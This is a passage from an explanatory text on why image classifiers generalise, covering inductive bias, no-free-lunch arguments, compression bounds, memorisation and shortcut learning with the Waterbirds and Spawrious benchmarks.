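*Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) reviews two sets of later replications that complicate the explanation. In the first, people generalised more broadly when they saw the examples one after another than when they saw them side by side, and raising the number of successive examples from three to six made no significant difference. Neither result fits the size principle, under which timing should not matter and six examples should have a much stronger effect than three. In the second set, of twelve experiments, three examples narrowed people's choices whether they appeared together or in succession. When Caplan pooled the data from those twelve experiments, the number of examples and their timing both affected people's choices, but only in the first block of trials. In the second block, people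 generalised narrowly in every condition, which Caplan thinks is because they had got used to the distinctions the task involved.

In Caplan's rival model, the learner builds a single candidate meaning from the features that stand out in the examples, and revises it only when necessary. This model also needs a bias. To reproduce people's preference for middle-level words like "dog", it makes the features at that level more noticeable from the start, which Caplan describes as a placeholder for a fuller theory of attention. The replications therefore count against exact Bayesian calculation as an account of people's mental processes, but not against the point that a handful of examples can teach a word only to someone who already favours some meanings.

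Xu and Tenenbaum's learner considers only the groups in a tree of nested categories, which they built from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. All other sets of objects have a prior of zero, which no number of examples can raise. If the learner instead gave equal priors to every possible set of objects, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples seen so far, and the learner would again be a lookup table. The principle also can't help the learner choose between two meanings of equal size that both cover the examples. Each such example changes their probabilities by the same factor, so the learner's original preference between "dog" and a grue-like rival of the same size never changes.

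The students already had the concept "dog" when they met Mr. Frog. They had to work out which of their existing concepts a new word stood for, which is much easier than acquiring the concept from pixels. Ordinary classifier training also lacks the size principle. Suppose all the dogs in a collection are Dalmatians and all the non-dogs are cats. The rules "Dalmatian" and "dog" then both label every photo correctly. Cross-entropy compares outputs with labels one photo at a time, so it doesn't measure how unlikely it would be for every dog to be a Dalmatian if the label meant "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum raise the same difficulty for theories in which children learn words by association, since after three Dalmatians a child has heard the word equally often with dog features and with Dalmatian features.

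### Does the argument prove too much?

Trained networks classify most new photos correctly, even though rival rules also fit the labels they learned from. The existence of rival rules therefore doesn't show that "dog" can't be learned from labelled photos. If it did, the same reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could in principle have in mind a bizarre question that happens to give the same labels, but people who build classifiers rarely worry about this.

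Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the no-free-lunch theorems describe learning algorithms that take only data. Many standard methods also take a set of rules that the user chooses for the problem. For any reasonably small set, picking the rule with the fewest training errors provably comes close to the best rule in the set, while picking the one with the most errors provably comes close to the worst. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, whether or not the universe is orderly.

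Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to a mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober finds in David Hume's argument that nothing can justify reasoning from past to future. Every such inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The builder of a dog classifier can rely on local assumptions, for example that brightening a photo by one unit does not change whether it shows a dog. These need support too, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the demand for justification may never end. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that a method can be justified relative to a set of rules, though no set of rules has an absolute justification.

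Wolpert does not accept that such guarantees settle which algorithm to use. The guarantees hold the target function fixed and average over possible training sets, and they usually count errors on all images, including those in the training set. Someone with one training set wants to know the expected error on the remaining images given that set, which depends on which targets are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that the two ways of counting errors often give practically the same result. Wolpert insists that the step from one kind of statement to the other is invalid however many images there are. This dispute is part of an older one between Bayesian and other statisticians. It makes little difference to the dog classifier, because on either view the photos give good results only when combined with a set of rules, or a weighting of targets, that suits dogs.

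In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute the equal weighting, arguing that real labels have a structure that almost all of the labellings in Wolpert's average lack. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, with a shorter program meaning more structure. Listing the labels for 2,000 photos, each "dog" or "non-dog", takes 2,000 bits. At most one in 2⁹⁹ of the possible labellings can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than that.

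Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels belong to this tiny minority. They used trained networks to compress the labels of photo collections including CIFAR-10. Recovering the labels required the network's compressed weights, the code to run it, and corrections for its mistakes, which together were still much shorter than a plain list of the labels. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn at random from all possible labellings.

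Structure of this kind makes learning possible even with an enormous set of rules, provided that the learner prefers those with short programs. If *K* is the length in bits of a rule's shortest self-contained program, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( ( *K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2*m* ).

This bound depends on the length of a rule's program instead of the number of rules. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos and δ = 0.01, a rule whose program fits into about 4.6 kilobytes has a generalisation gap of at most ten percentage points. The weights of the textbook's small network take up about 6 megabytes before compression, so the bound is informative only for networks that compress extremely well.

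The same reasoning gives much stronger results for choosing between finished models. Goldblum and colleagues consider a comparison of 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples. With 99% probability, the chosen model's validation error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error (their formula as printed gives about 2.4). This helps explain why reusing held-out data did so little harm in the Kaggle competitions.

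Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models. Their conclusion is convincing as a rejection of the equal weighting, and it refutes the claim that labelled photos can never produce a good classifier. But their learner succeeds because it gives more weight to shorter programs. This is an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, and although it suits real-world data, it did not come from the labels.

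The preference for shorter programs also faces Goodman's problem about vocabulary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. That amount is negligible for a million labels, but it can still reverse the order of two rules whose programs differ by only a few hundred bits. In any ordinary language, though, the preference eliminates the rule that switches from dogs to cats when a recent product appears, because its program has to recognise cats and recent products as well as dogs.

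A preference for shorter programs helps less when a competing rule is simpler than the concept. For example, a program that counts green pixels in the lower half of the picture, and so detects grass, takes a few lines, while one that recognises dogs is far longer. If both fit all the labels, a learner that prefers the shorter program will choose the one that detects grass. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish failing on a learning problem from failing on test images of another kind, and their bound, like the earlier ones, covers only the source distribution.

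## Why do networks still recognise dogs they have never seen?

The 2,000 labels in the textbook's example are compatible with every possible labelling of the photos outside the training set, yet the network classified roughly four in five new photos correctly. Some of the information that the labels lack comes from the network's design, and some from the altered copies that augmentation adds to the training photos. Neural networks also tend to fit their data with simple functions, although researchers disagree about how much of this tendency is due to gradient descent.

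### A dog moved across the frame

Suppose every dog in the training photos sits in the bottom right of the picture. If a network has separate weights for each part of the picture, the weights for the top left never adjust to dogs. A convolutional network avoids this problem through weight sharing. Each filter has the same weights at every position, so whatever it detects in one place it also detects everywhere else.

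Sharing also greatly reduces the number of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and a constant, and it can produce an output at each of the 32,400 positions in one of the textbook's photos. If each of those outputs instead had its own weight for every one of the photo's 97,200 numbers, the layer would need about 3.1 billion weights.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, explain that a network should be able to recognise a dog in the top left after training on the same dog in the bottom right, even though the dog covers none of the same pixels. If *T* shifts a picture and *f* is a convolutional layer, then

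*f*(*Tx*) = *T f*(*x*),

so shifting the picture shifts the layer's responses by the same amount. Later layers pool these responses over larger and larger regions, which makes the exact position matter less.

Mitchell and Bowers demonstrated the effect on a much simpler task, copying five-digit binary numbers. They trained two small networks on the 16 even numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. Both networks copied every training number correctly. On the odd numbers, the network with separate weights scored 12% and the convolutional one 100%, averaged over 100 runs. In the network with separate weights, the weights leading from the last digit never changed because that digit was always 0 in training. The convolutional network reused at the last position what it had learned at the others. It succeeded because it could represent fewer functions, and those it could not represent were unsuitable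 for the task.

Mitchell and Bowers built into the network the assumption that position is irrelevant to copying, which the digits in the training set did not show. Designers of image classifiers likewise build in the assumption that a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the image. Weight sharing alone does not handle changes in rotation, size or lighting.

A network can also learn to treat positions alike without such a strict rule. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a photo into patches and learns how to combine information from them. Convolutional networks treat positions alike in theory, but in practice sampling errors called aliasing interfere.

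### Augmentation as a claim about dogs

Augmentation adds a similar kind of information. Anyone who trains a network on mirrored photos with unchanged labels assumes that a mirrored dog is still a dog. More generally, the assumption is that label(*T*(*x*)) = label(*x*) for every alteration *T* in the chosen set. This can be false, for instance when a random crop cuts out the dog and leaves a patch of lawn labelled "dog".

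An experiment with random labels shows how much such claims can contribute. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, with and without augmentation. They then discarded the last layers and used the rest to turn each photo into a list of features. To test these features, they classified each new photo by the true labels of the 20 training photos with the most similar features.

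| How the network was trained | Accuracy using its features |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random starting weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% |

Training on random labels without augmentation made the features worse than those of an untrained network, but adding augmentation made them nearly as good as features learned from true labels without augmentation. The random labels contained no information about the classes, so the improvement must have come from the photos, the augmentation and the network's design.

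Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the result to the network's limited capacity. Each pass through the photos uses new crops, reflections and colour changes. The network cannot store a separate label for every altered copy, so it can fit the labels only by responding similarly to all copies of a photo. Features that survive cropping and recolouring, perhaps including the shape of an animal's head, also help tell classes apart. The last layers then attach the random labels to these features.

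The explanation is plausible but incomplete, and Anagnostidis and colleagues say it needs a better theory of how networks learn features. Training was slow, with no visible progress for up to 3,000 epochs in one run. The network's outputs still followed the random labels, and its features became useful for recognising dogs only when the researchers reintroduced the true labels.

### A preference for simple functions

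Position and mirroring account for only some of the haphazard labellings that a network avoids. In practice, a preference for simple functions, known as simplicity bias, rules out most of the rest. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one of several definitions of complexity. It gradually blends one training image into another and adds up the sizes of all the changes in the network's output along the way. If the output rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, the total is 0.8. If it swings between those values five times, the total is 4, so the function is more complex by this measure.

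There is good evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn shared patterns before fitting noise, and *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews other evidence. Early in training, a linear classifier can account for much of what a highly non-linear network does. In another experiment, networks relied more on a feature that separated the classes with a single straight boundary than on one that needed several, even when the simpler feature left a narrower margin between the classes.

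Many researchers attribute this preference to gradient descent, especially the usual stochastic version, which estimates each step from a small random batch of photos. Wilson cites two results against this view. In the first, large convolutional networks trained on the whole collection at every step did nearly as well as those trained on random batches. In the second, researchers replaced gradient descent with drawing weights at random until a network happened to fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

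Wilson argues that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions that generalise than produce complicated ones that fit the same photos, so a random search is likely to find a good setting. Random search is practical only for small problems, however, because the chance of fitting all the labels by luck shrinks rapidly as photos are added. Wilson accepts that stochastic gradient descent can improve generalisation, but the experiments suggest that its bias is not necessary for reasonable results.

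The network's design seems to matter more. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes networks as biased towards simple functions even before training. Teney and colleagues trace much of this bias to the activation function, the non-linear step in each layer. This is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The researchers searched for activation functions that gave better results on held-out data, without requiring these functions to be smooth or simple.

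On four collections of small images, including CIFAR-10, the new activation functions improved classification only slightly. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smoother version already in wide use. But when the task was to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, the best new functions made the networks both more complex and more accurate. Networks with adjusted activation functions also matched decision trees on 16 collections of tabular data, where ordinary networks had generally done worse.

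Simplicity helps with dogs because similar photos usually have the same label. In tabular data, however, a small change, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer. The image experiments used small networks without convolution, so they do not show that the ReLU is close to ideal for every image classifier.

### Fitting a wrong label without harm

A preference for simple functions can also explain benign overfitting, in which a network fits mislabelled photos and still does well on new ones. "Overfitting" here broadly means fitting the training data more closely than its noise seems to justify. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review, separates this sense from the expectation that such a fit will predict poorly.

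A small linear model with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Ten photos each have a muzzle feature *s*, which is +1 if a dog's muzzle is visible and −1 otherwise. Each photo also has one accidental detail that none of the others has, such as a red collar or a blurred corner. The correct score is +1 for a dog and −1 for a non-dog. Nine photos have labels that match the muzzle feature. The tenth shows a cat but is labelled "dog".

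The model gives photo *i* the score *a s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *a* is the weight on the muzzle feature *s*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ is the weight on that photo's own detail. It has 11 weights and only 10 labels to fit. For any *a*, setting *b*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *a s*ᵢ fits every label *y*ᵢ exactly. With *a* = 0, the model is a lookup table that stores each label as the weight on an accidental detail, and it gives a score of 0 to a new photo with none of those details.

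Now suppose the learner prefers the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares:

*a*² + 9(1 − *a*)² + (1 + *a*)².

This is lowest at *a* = 8/11, or about 0.73. The mislabelled cat scores −0.73 from the muzzle feature and +1.73 from its own detail, so the model labels it "dog", as training requires. A new photo without any of the old details scores +0.73 if a muzzle is visible and −0.73 if not. The model has memorised the wrong label, but this does not change how it labels any such photo. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches this solution if all the weights start at zero.

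The same preference helps explain double descent, in which test error falls a second time as models grow, after the fall and rise of the classical U-shaped curve. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), this second fall may come once the model is large enough to fit all the training labels. The error is often highest around the size at which this first becomes possible.

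Another made-up example has two photos of dogs. The correct score for both is 1, but people rated them 1.0 and 1.2. Both photos show a muzzle, their brightness values are 1.0 and 1.1, and only the first dog wears a collar. A new photo shows a dog with a visible muzzle, a brightness of 0.5 and no collar. The table gives the best-fitting linear model for each set of features, or the one with the smallest weights if several fit equally well.

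| Features | Weights | Fits both ratings? | Score for the new dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| muzzle | 1.1 | no | 1.10 |
| muzzle, brightness | −1, 2 | yes | 0.00 |
| muzzle, brightness, collar | 0.54, 0.60, −0.14 | yes | 0.84 |

With one feature, the model averages the ratings. With two, only one pair of weights fits both ratings, and it has to turn a difference of 0.1 in brightness into a difference of 0.2 in the ratings. This makes the weights large and the prediction for the darker photo bad. With three features, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The set with the smallest weights spreads the difference over brightness and the collar, and its prediction is much better. The extra feature gives the model more ways to fit the ratings, so the preference for small weights can have an effect.

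*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) refers to work that found that curves can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learner's inductive bias.

### Wilson's case for soft biases

Wilson argues that benign overfitting and double descent require no new theory of generalisation. He links them through soft inductive bias, which allows every function but prefers some to others. Penalising a network for treating positions in an image differently is a soft bias, because enough evidence can outweigh the penalty, whereas removing weights so that the network must treat them alike is a hard restriction.

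Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with each power of *x*:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ *w*ⱼ², with γ > 1.

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the loss, while the same coefficient on *x*¹⁰ adds 1,024. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial stays close to that line, because the higher powers would add a penalty without improving the fit. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and can fit every point. Wilson shows a polynomial of order 150 that does both, just as the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments fitted both true and random labels.

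Existing theory can also express such preferences. Give each rule *h* a share *P*(*h*) of a total weight of 1, before looking at the training photos. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( ( ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2*m* ).

A rule with a large share has a useful guarantee no matter how many other rules are possible. The bound based on program length is a special case, in which shorter programs have larger shares. Wilson cites a guarantee of this kind for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights. With at least 95% probability, the network's error is at most 16.6%. Rademacher complexity does not account for preferences among rules, so it cannot give such a guarantee for a network that can fit noise.

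Wilson argues convincingly that neither phenomenon is unique to neural networks, since both appear in linear models. *Deep learning* had suggested that a "fundamentally new principle" was involved, but Wilson replies that the relevant bounds have existed for decades. However, these bounds start from a trained network that is already simple enough to compress, so they do not explain why training produced a simple network. Wilson reports that larger networks often learn simpler functions than smaller ones and calls the reason an open question.

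The linear examples also start with a muzzle feature, whereas an image classifier has to construct its features from pixels. Wilson thinks this ability, called representation learning, is the main thing that sets neural networks apart. It lets a network learn which photos to treat as similar, even when their pixels differ greatly. Wilson says it is not entirely clear why networks do this so efficiently.

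### A breed seen once

Memorising a wrong label did no harm in the ten-photo example, and memorising a correct one can help. Suppose the tenth photo shows a Komondor, a breed whose long white cords of hair can hide its muzzle, and its accidental detail is the corded coat. The muzzle feature is −1 and the label is "dog", as for the mislabelled cat, so the weights are the same. A new photo of a Komondor has the same coat and scores −0.73 + 1.73 = 1, so it is correctly classified as a dog. Without the weight on the coat, the score would be −0.73.

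*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) presents a theory in which each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as breeds of dog photographed from different angles. A few are common and very many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. Many subpopulations will then appear only once in a collection of photos. If the learner cannot work out the label of such a photo from the others, it can fit the label only by memorising it.

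The benefit of memorising a photo depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about one in *n* images, where *n* is the size of the training set, a new sample of the same size will probably contain another example, and fitting the single photo improves accuracy by roughly 1/*n*. If the subpopulation is far rarer, or the photo is a one-off oddity, fitting it improves accuracy by almost nothing. A learner with only one photo cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to memorise the useless examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

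The argument also applies to some labelling errors. If the only Komondor in a collection is labelled "non-dog", and labels are usually correct, the learner's best guess is the label it was given. But if the mislabelled photo shows one of hundreds of Labradors, the learner can detect the mistake from the other labels, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on leaving the single examples unfitted:

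expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted).

The factor τ depends on the number of photos and how the frequencies are distributed. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 photos from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the photos are the only example of their subpopulation, and each one left unfitted adds at least 0.47/*n* to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these photos has an error about seven percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15%.

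The theory assumes that fitting one photo changes the classifier's output for others from the same subpopulation. A lookup table does not meet this condition, because storing one photo of a Komondor does not help it recognise another. A network can meet it if its features place the two photos close together. The benefit of memorisation therefore also depends on an inductive bias, which determines which new photos a memorised label will affect.

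A large generalisation gap is a poor reason to remove memorisation, because removing it can lower accuracy on new photos as well as on the training photos.

### What the memorised photos contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real photo collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training photos, and compared the networks that had trained on a given photo with those that had not. This avoided retraining the network many times for each photo with that photo left out, which measuring memorisation directly would require.

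About 32% of the ImageNet photos had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of photos at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised photos therefore helped accuracy slightly more than random ones, even though they included mislabelled photos and outliers that seem useless.

A second analysis found 1,641 pairs of one training photo and one test photo in ImageNet where including the training photo made the test photo much easier to classify. The pairs involved 1,462 test photos, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those photos depended strongly on only one training photo. The two photos in a pair usually looked very similar.

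CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, gave the clearest result. Removing the training photos that belonged to such pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test photos in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for almost all of the overall drop. This fits Feldman's theory, which predicts that each memorised photo helps the network classify a few similar photos and has little effect on others.

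Some of these pairs result from how people assembled the collections. Feldman and Zhang report that the strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Recognising a second copy of a photo is little evidence that a network can recognise another dog of the same breed. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of the pairs behind them showed similar subjects in photos from different series.

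### Suppressing memorisation

Removing a photo also removes everything else a network could learn from it. Becker and colleagues kept the photos and tried to suppress memorisation instead. They attached their random-label head, the extra layer that reached about 70% on ImageNet, to a vision transformer. They then added a penalty that changed the transformer's features whenever the head predicted a random label correctly. The head learned to identify individual photos, and the penalty pushed the features towards making this impossible.

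On ImageNet, a suitable penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5% and lowered training accuracy. The gain disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels in every epoch so that the network could not memorise them. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the test accuracy of a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, and left its training accuracy unchanged. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same result, so the difference from ImageNet seems to come from the dataset and not the network design.

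Becker and colleagues propose that memorisation helps when a collection has too few examples of some kinds of image. Without it, a network has to rely on whatever those few examples share, which may be an accident of the sample. In support of this, the penalty on memorisation improved accuracy on ImageNet only when they used a large part of the collection. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training photos. As expected, the penalty helped when they added wrong labels to ImageNet.

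Near-duplicates again explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, since the penalty did less damage on a version of the collection without them. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer, it did not remove memorisation from the whole network, and the random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers. Applying it to every layer prevented this shift but did not improve test accuracy.

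The two studies also measure different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between Feldman and Zhang's scores and the random-label accuracy for the same photos was only 0.08. Becker and colleagues argue that the earlier score mainly measures whether the rest of the collection is enough to predict a photo's label. Two nearly identical photos of a Komondor could both score low because either one is enough to predict the other's label, even if the network has memorised both. The random-label head tests whether the features identify a photo, regardless of whether this helps predict its true label. Both sets of results suggest that memorisation can help on new photos, but they do not give a single measure of how much a network needs.

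### When more photos change the rule

The photos and the bias work together, because a preference for simple rules matters less as evidence against them accumulates. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this as a total cost in bits:

total cost = length of the rule + *N* × average cost of encoding a label with the rule's help.

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of photos *N*. A longer rule therefore gives a smaller total only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds in length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rule for grass takes 2,000 bits and a rule for dogs takes 100,000. The dog rule predicts every label, while the grass rule is right 95% of the time and needs about 0.29 extra bits per label to correct its errors. The dog rule gives the smaller total after about 342,000 photos. If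 the grass rule were right only 80% of the time, about 136,000 would be enough.

Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that networks switched from one feature to another in the order it predicts. Real networks don't literally minimise this cost, but *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for Bayesian learning, which can favour a simple but less accurate solution while there are few examples.

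More photos do not always favour the intended rule. Marty and colleagues also consider complex clues to where a photo came from, which can improve predictions on photos from the same source but fail elsewhere. With few photos, learning these clues takes more bits than it saves, so the preference for simplicity favours the intended rule. With many photos, learning them can save more bits than it takes. If grass goes with the label in every photo, the grass rule still needs 98,000 fewer bits than the intended rule, however many photos the source supplies.

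## What do classifiers learn when the background also fits the labels?

In most collections, grass does not perfectly match the label "dog", since a few dogs stand on sand or carpet. A network can still learn to rely on the grass. Researchers call this a shortcut, a rule that fits the labels in the source distribution by using something other than the intended concept.

### Grass at 95 per cent

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 dogs and 1,000 non-dogs, and 950 of the dogs but only 50 of the non-dogs are on grass. The rule "grass means dog" labels 1,900 of the 2,000 photos correctly, or 95%. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, with or without grass, because some dogs are curled up and some foxes look like dogs.

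| Rule | Training photos | Held-out photos | Backgrounds reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The held-out photos have the same mix of backgrounds, so anyone who chose between the two rules by validation accuracy would pick the grass rule. If 95% of the non-dogs and only 5% of the dogs were on grass, the grass rule would score 5%.

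Combining the two clues does not help. If they err independently, the best way to combine them is to give each a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

grass: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94; shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20.

Each clue adds its weight if it points to "dog" and subtracts it otherwise, and a positive total means "dog". Grass outweighs shape whenever the two clues disagree, so the combined rule gives the same labels as the grass rule. No other rule based on these two clues does better on the source distribution. A learner with unlimited photos from this source would therefore still label them by the grass. Shape would decide the label only if it were right more than 95% of the time.

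The last column gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the classifier does worst. The grass rule misclassifies every dog that isn't on grass. The held-out photos include such dogs, so someone who sorted the results by background would notice the problem, but they would have to suspect the background first. When the correlation is complete, no photo separates the shortcut from the concept, so sorting the results wouldn't reveal the problem.

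*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) reports the same kind of wrong choice with text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then trained a second after removing many words that would not be useful elsewhere, such as authors' names. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so picking the one with the better held-out score would have meant picking the worse classifier.

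### The husky and the tank

The best-known shortcut involving dogs comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photos to train a classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves. They chose the photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal.

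Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose, though people often retell this as an accident. They wanted to test whether people would notice the fault, and whether highlighting the parts of an image behind a prediction would help. They showed 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow that it labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow that it labelled "husky". At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After seeing the highlighted images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The study is therefore evidence about how well people detect shortcuts, not about how often networks learn them from photos that weren't chosen to teach them.

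A second popular story is probably untrue. In one version, US Army researchers train a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classifies 100 held-out photos perfectly, then does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, collects many versions and finds that none leads back to an original report. They also differ on almost everything, including whether the network detected the weather, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

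According to the essay, the story most likely began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, after a talk on detecting tanks, he had suggested the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, whose method reduced photos to edges and so removed overall brightness. Kanal later wrote that the method worked so well that the Army kept the results secret, which would explain why no published reply corrected the rumour.

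Whether the tank detector would count as overfitted depends on the version of the story. In some versions, the network fails on held-out photos from the original shoot, which is overfitting in the narrow sense. In the version above, it gets all of those right and fails only on photos from elsewhere. It has learned a real pattern in its source, and the fault lies in how the researchers collected the photos. Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on NN Generalization*, call this selection bias, a term from epidemiology for when the choice of examples leads to a different result than the whole target population would have given. More photos from the same days would not help, but a few photos of tanks in sunshine would count against the rule about the weather.

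Branwen argues that a modern network is less likely to make this mistake, because programs now commonly standardise brightness and vary it during augmentation, and because large collections include photos from many photographers. This argument is plausible for brightness, but it does not extend to grass, because changing a photo's brightness does not remove the grass, and many people photograph dogs on grass.

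### Birds on the wrong background

To measure how much a classifier relies on backgrounds, researchers need photos in which they control how often each background appears with each label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created such a collection, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. In the test photos, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training.

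Sagawa and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these photos using the standard method of minimising average loss. The table gives its results with standard settings and with strong versions of two common remedies for overfitting. They weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training photos, so the average approximates accuracy on an ordinary held-out test.

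| Training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard settings, 300 epochs | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| strong weight decay | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| early stopping after 1 epoch | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

A classifier can have an average accuracy of 97.3% but an accuracy of only 60% in its worst group. If that group is waterbirds on land, it makes up 1.2% of the source distribution, so its mistakes add only about half a percentage point to the average error.

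The network with standard settings shows both failures that people call overfitting. It fitted every exception in its training photos but classified only 60% of new photos in the worst group correctly, a gap of 40 points. It probably used the background to classify most photos and memorised many of the exceptions. The other two rows support this explanation. When early stopping prevented the network from memorising the exceptions, both the gap and the accuracy on new photos in the worst group fell to nearly zero, so reducing overfitting can leave a network more dependent on a shortcut.

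Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a known error in which three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds, so a few of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

### Four breeds, six backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a similar test for dogs. A classifier must tell bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis apart against six backgrounds: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. Lynch and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, and varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day. They used a second program to caption each image and discarded images whose captions lacked important words such as "dog". The set contains 152,064 images in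 six versions, three for each of two kinds of shift.

In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own main background in training and a different one in the test. The easy version works like this:

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| bulldog | desert | dirt |
| dachshund | jungle | snow |
| labrador | dirt | desert |
| corgi | snow | jungle |

The training images come in two sets. Each breed's main background appears in 97% of its images in one set and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds show a beach. Some training methods can use the difference between the sets as a hint that the match between breed and background is unreliable. If the two sets are the same size, a rule based only on the background, with a random guess for beach images, scores about 94% in training but 0% in the test, where every dog appears on another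 breed's main background.

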